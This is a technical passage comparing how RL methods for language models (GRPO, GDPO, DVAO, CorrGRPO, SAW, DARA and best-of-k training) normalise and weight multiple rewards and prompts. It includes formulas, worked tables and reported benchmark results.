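In tool calling, WAS-PO's weighted training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's with three rewards and 3.9% higher with four, but 1.5% lower with two. Accuracy on new prompts did not improve. WAS-PO scored 0.438 against GDPO's 0.446 with three rewards, and about 0.49 against 0.52 with four. The researchers do not recommend WAS-PO for improving accuracy on new prompts, and they advise merging rewards that nearly duplicate each other.

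In their experiments with three rewards, GDPO was more accurate on new prompts than GRPO (0.446 against 0.397). With two or four rewards, the methods were about equally accurate.

### Changing only the divisor

Jiang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues go back to adding the rewards first, though the formula for DVAO hides this. DVAO (dynamic variance-adaptive advantage optimization) normalises each reward separately, then weights it by its standard deviation in the group. But multiplying a normalised reward by its standard deviation undoes the division. What remains is GRPO's sum minus its mean, over a different divisor:

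A = (R − mean of R) / (w₁σ₁ + ... + w_nσ_n).

Here R is the weighted total, and w_k and σ_k are the weight and standard deviation of reward k. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which is never larger than this sum and is much smaller when the rewards conflict.

CorrGRPO keeps the same numerator and divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. Therefore, a reward measured on a large scale can't dominate the divisor. In Hu and colleagues' example with three rewards, one large-scale reward supplied 91% of the variance under GRPO.

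The table gives the better answer's advantage in three groups of two answers, with the rewards weighted equally. In the first two groups, the worse answer earns nothing. In the third, one answer earns 1 on the first reward only, and the other earns 0.5 on the second reward only.

| Method | Meets one goal | Meets both goals | Rewards conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GRPO without division | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
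| GDPO, before the batch step | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| DVAO | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | Extremely large |

DVAO and CorrGRPO therefore don't fix the original fault, since meeting both goals still earns no more than meeting one. DVAO helps in the third case, where GRPO treats a small difference between conflicting totals as a large one. CorrGRPO makes that case worse because the correlations sum to zero, so the formula divides by only the tiny constant that guards against division by zero.

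Neither method changes the relative sizes of GRPO's advantages within a group, so any improvement must come from how much each prompt counts or from the overall size of the updates.

Outside evidence supports a modest benefit from DVAO at most, although the reported improvements are large. In maths with the 4B model, DVAO reached 42.2% accuracy and 99.9% length compliance, against 39.0% and 96.4% for plain summing. In tool calling with the 7B model, it reached 63.0% accuracy and 79.2% format compliance, against 58.4% and 76.4%. In tool-calling tests by Zheng and colleagues, DVAO was 1.7 points less accurate than GDPO with their 1.5B model and 0.6 points more accurate with their 3B model. In their maths tests, its accuracy was within 0.8 points of plain summing's on all three models, and it had fewer overlong answers on two of them.

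Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on coding with seven rewards. It solved 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points more problems than GRPO on average across four test sets, depending on the model's size. The largest model solved 55 of 228 programming problems with CorrGRPO, compared with 36 with GRPO. But the share of its programs that ran without errors fell from 85.5% to 80.7%, so not every reward improved. In tool calling, average scores rose by 1.8 to 2.7 points.

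CorrGRPO also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. A combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% with one 3B model but fell from 80.3% to 79.6% with an 8B model.

Smaller updates may explain some of these gains. If the seven coding rewards were all yes-or-no, and half the answers met all seven while the other half met none, CorrGRPO's advantages would be roughly a tenth the size of GRPO's. Hu and colleagues report that their models' outputs stayed more varied during training, which would fit this explanation. Comparing CorrGRPO with GRPO at several learning rates would help to test it. No independent test of CorrGRPO appears to exist.

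### Should a nearly solved goal count more or less?

He and colleagues argue that reward weights should change as the model masters each goal. In their tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was still rising. Once a graded reward has levelled off, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, which GDPO can magnify because it rescales even tiny differences to the standard size. In one of their examples, fluctuations of ±0.05 become advantages of ±1.41.

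SAW (stage-aware dynamic weighting) weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation over the batch divided by the mean. For a yes-or-no reward this equals √((1 − p)/p), where p is the fraction of the batch that earns the reward, so a goal loses weight as the model meets it more often.

In tool calling, SAW improved accuracy over GRPO by 0.98 points with a 1.5B model and 0.08 points with a 3B model. Its gains over GDPO were 0.20 and 1.04 points, respectively. A more compute-intensive method that sets the weights from gradients came within 0.2 points of SAW in three of the four comparisons. These effects are small, and no outside team appears to have confirmed them.

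DARA, SAW and DVAO all adjust GDPO's normalised rewards, but in different directions. The table shows the weight each method gives a yes-or-no reward, relative to the weight it gives a reward that half the answers earn. All the figures assume groups of 16 answers and the same success rate on every prompt. The DVAO figures also assume a group with exactly the stated number of successes.

| Answers that meet the goal | DARA | SAW | DVAO |
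|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 1.25 | 3.87 | 0.48 |
| 8 in 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 in 16 | 1.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

DARA gives extra weight to a nearly solved goal, while SAW and DVAO reduce its weight. For a nearly hopeless goal, DARA and SAW increase the weight and DVAO reduces it. None of these formulas accounts for how serious a failure is. If a model passes a safety check 94% of the time, the remaining 6% may matter most, and adding weight, as DARA does, makes sense. A designer may be happy to stop at 94% if the goal is a preference for short answers.

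### Some prompts count more than others

Normalisation also changes the balance between prompts, even with a single reward. Olaleye and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's group weights the prompt by 1 over that standard deviation, if the standard deviation is treated as a constant. We can use this weighting to work out what training maximises when the reward is right-or-wrong and the groups are large.

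Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt. The reward has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, the average update follows ∇p, the direction in which p rises fastest. With the division, the update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so this update is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p). Training therefore performs gradient ascent on the sum of 2 arcsin(√p) over the prompts instead of the sum of their success rates.

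| Success rate p | Value of a small gain, plain success rate | Value of the same gain, with division |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 |

Compared with using the plain success rate, normalisation gives more weight to prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. Their updates can still be smaller than those from other prompts, because extreme success rates are harder to change. If we describe the model by its log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, a small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The update to the log-odds at p = 1% is then about 25 times smaller than at p = 50% without normalisation, and about 5 times smaller with it.

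As an outer aggregator over prompts, the arcsine function is concave below a success rate of 50% and convex above it. Success rates of 30% on two prompts score 2.32, more than the 2.21 for rates of 10% and 50%. But rates of 70% on both score 3.96, less than the 4.07 for rates of 50% and 90%. The same algorithm therefore favours equal success rates on prompts that the model mostly fails, but unequal rates on prompts that it mostly solves.

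Small groups weaken this effect. In a group of two, the standard deviation is 0.71 whenever the answers differ, so the division does not reweight prompts. In a group of four it is 0.50 or 0.58, as Olaleye and colleagues note, so the division reweights them only slightly. Even with 16 answers, a prompt with a 1% success rate produces no correct answer 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from it.

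Using one standard deviation for the whole batch removes the reweighting. But if the algorithm also subtracts the batch's mean, answers to easy prompts tend to get positive advantages just because the prompts are easy. In a test by Olaleye and colleagues with two rewards and three seeds, the training reward was 0.965 with batch-level normalisation and 0.986 with GDPO.

### Rewarding the best of several answers

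A designer can also choose an aggregator for the scores of different answers to the same prompt. GRPO reinforces each answer according to its own score. Best-of-k training instead takes the highest score among k answers to each prompt, then averages over prompts. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and each answer is independently correct with probability p, the expected score on a prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one answer is correct.

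The value of a small gain in p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, this is 7.5 at a success rate of 1% and 0.06 at 50%. Unlike the arcsine function, this reward gives more weight to hard prompts but not to those the model almost always solves.

A maximum also rewards variety. Suppose exactly one of two methods will solve a problem, each is equally likely to be the right one, and the model can't tell which in advance. If the reward is the average score of its answers, every mixture of the two methods scores ½. If the reward is the best score of two answers, a model that always uses the same method still scores ½, but one that picks a method at random for each answer scores ¾. The same incentive made specialists valuable in teams with a maximum inside a mean. The score would be 1 if the two answers always used different methods, but independent samples from one model can't guarantee that.
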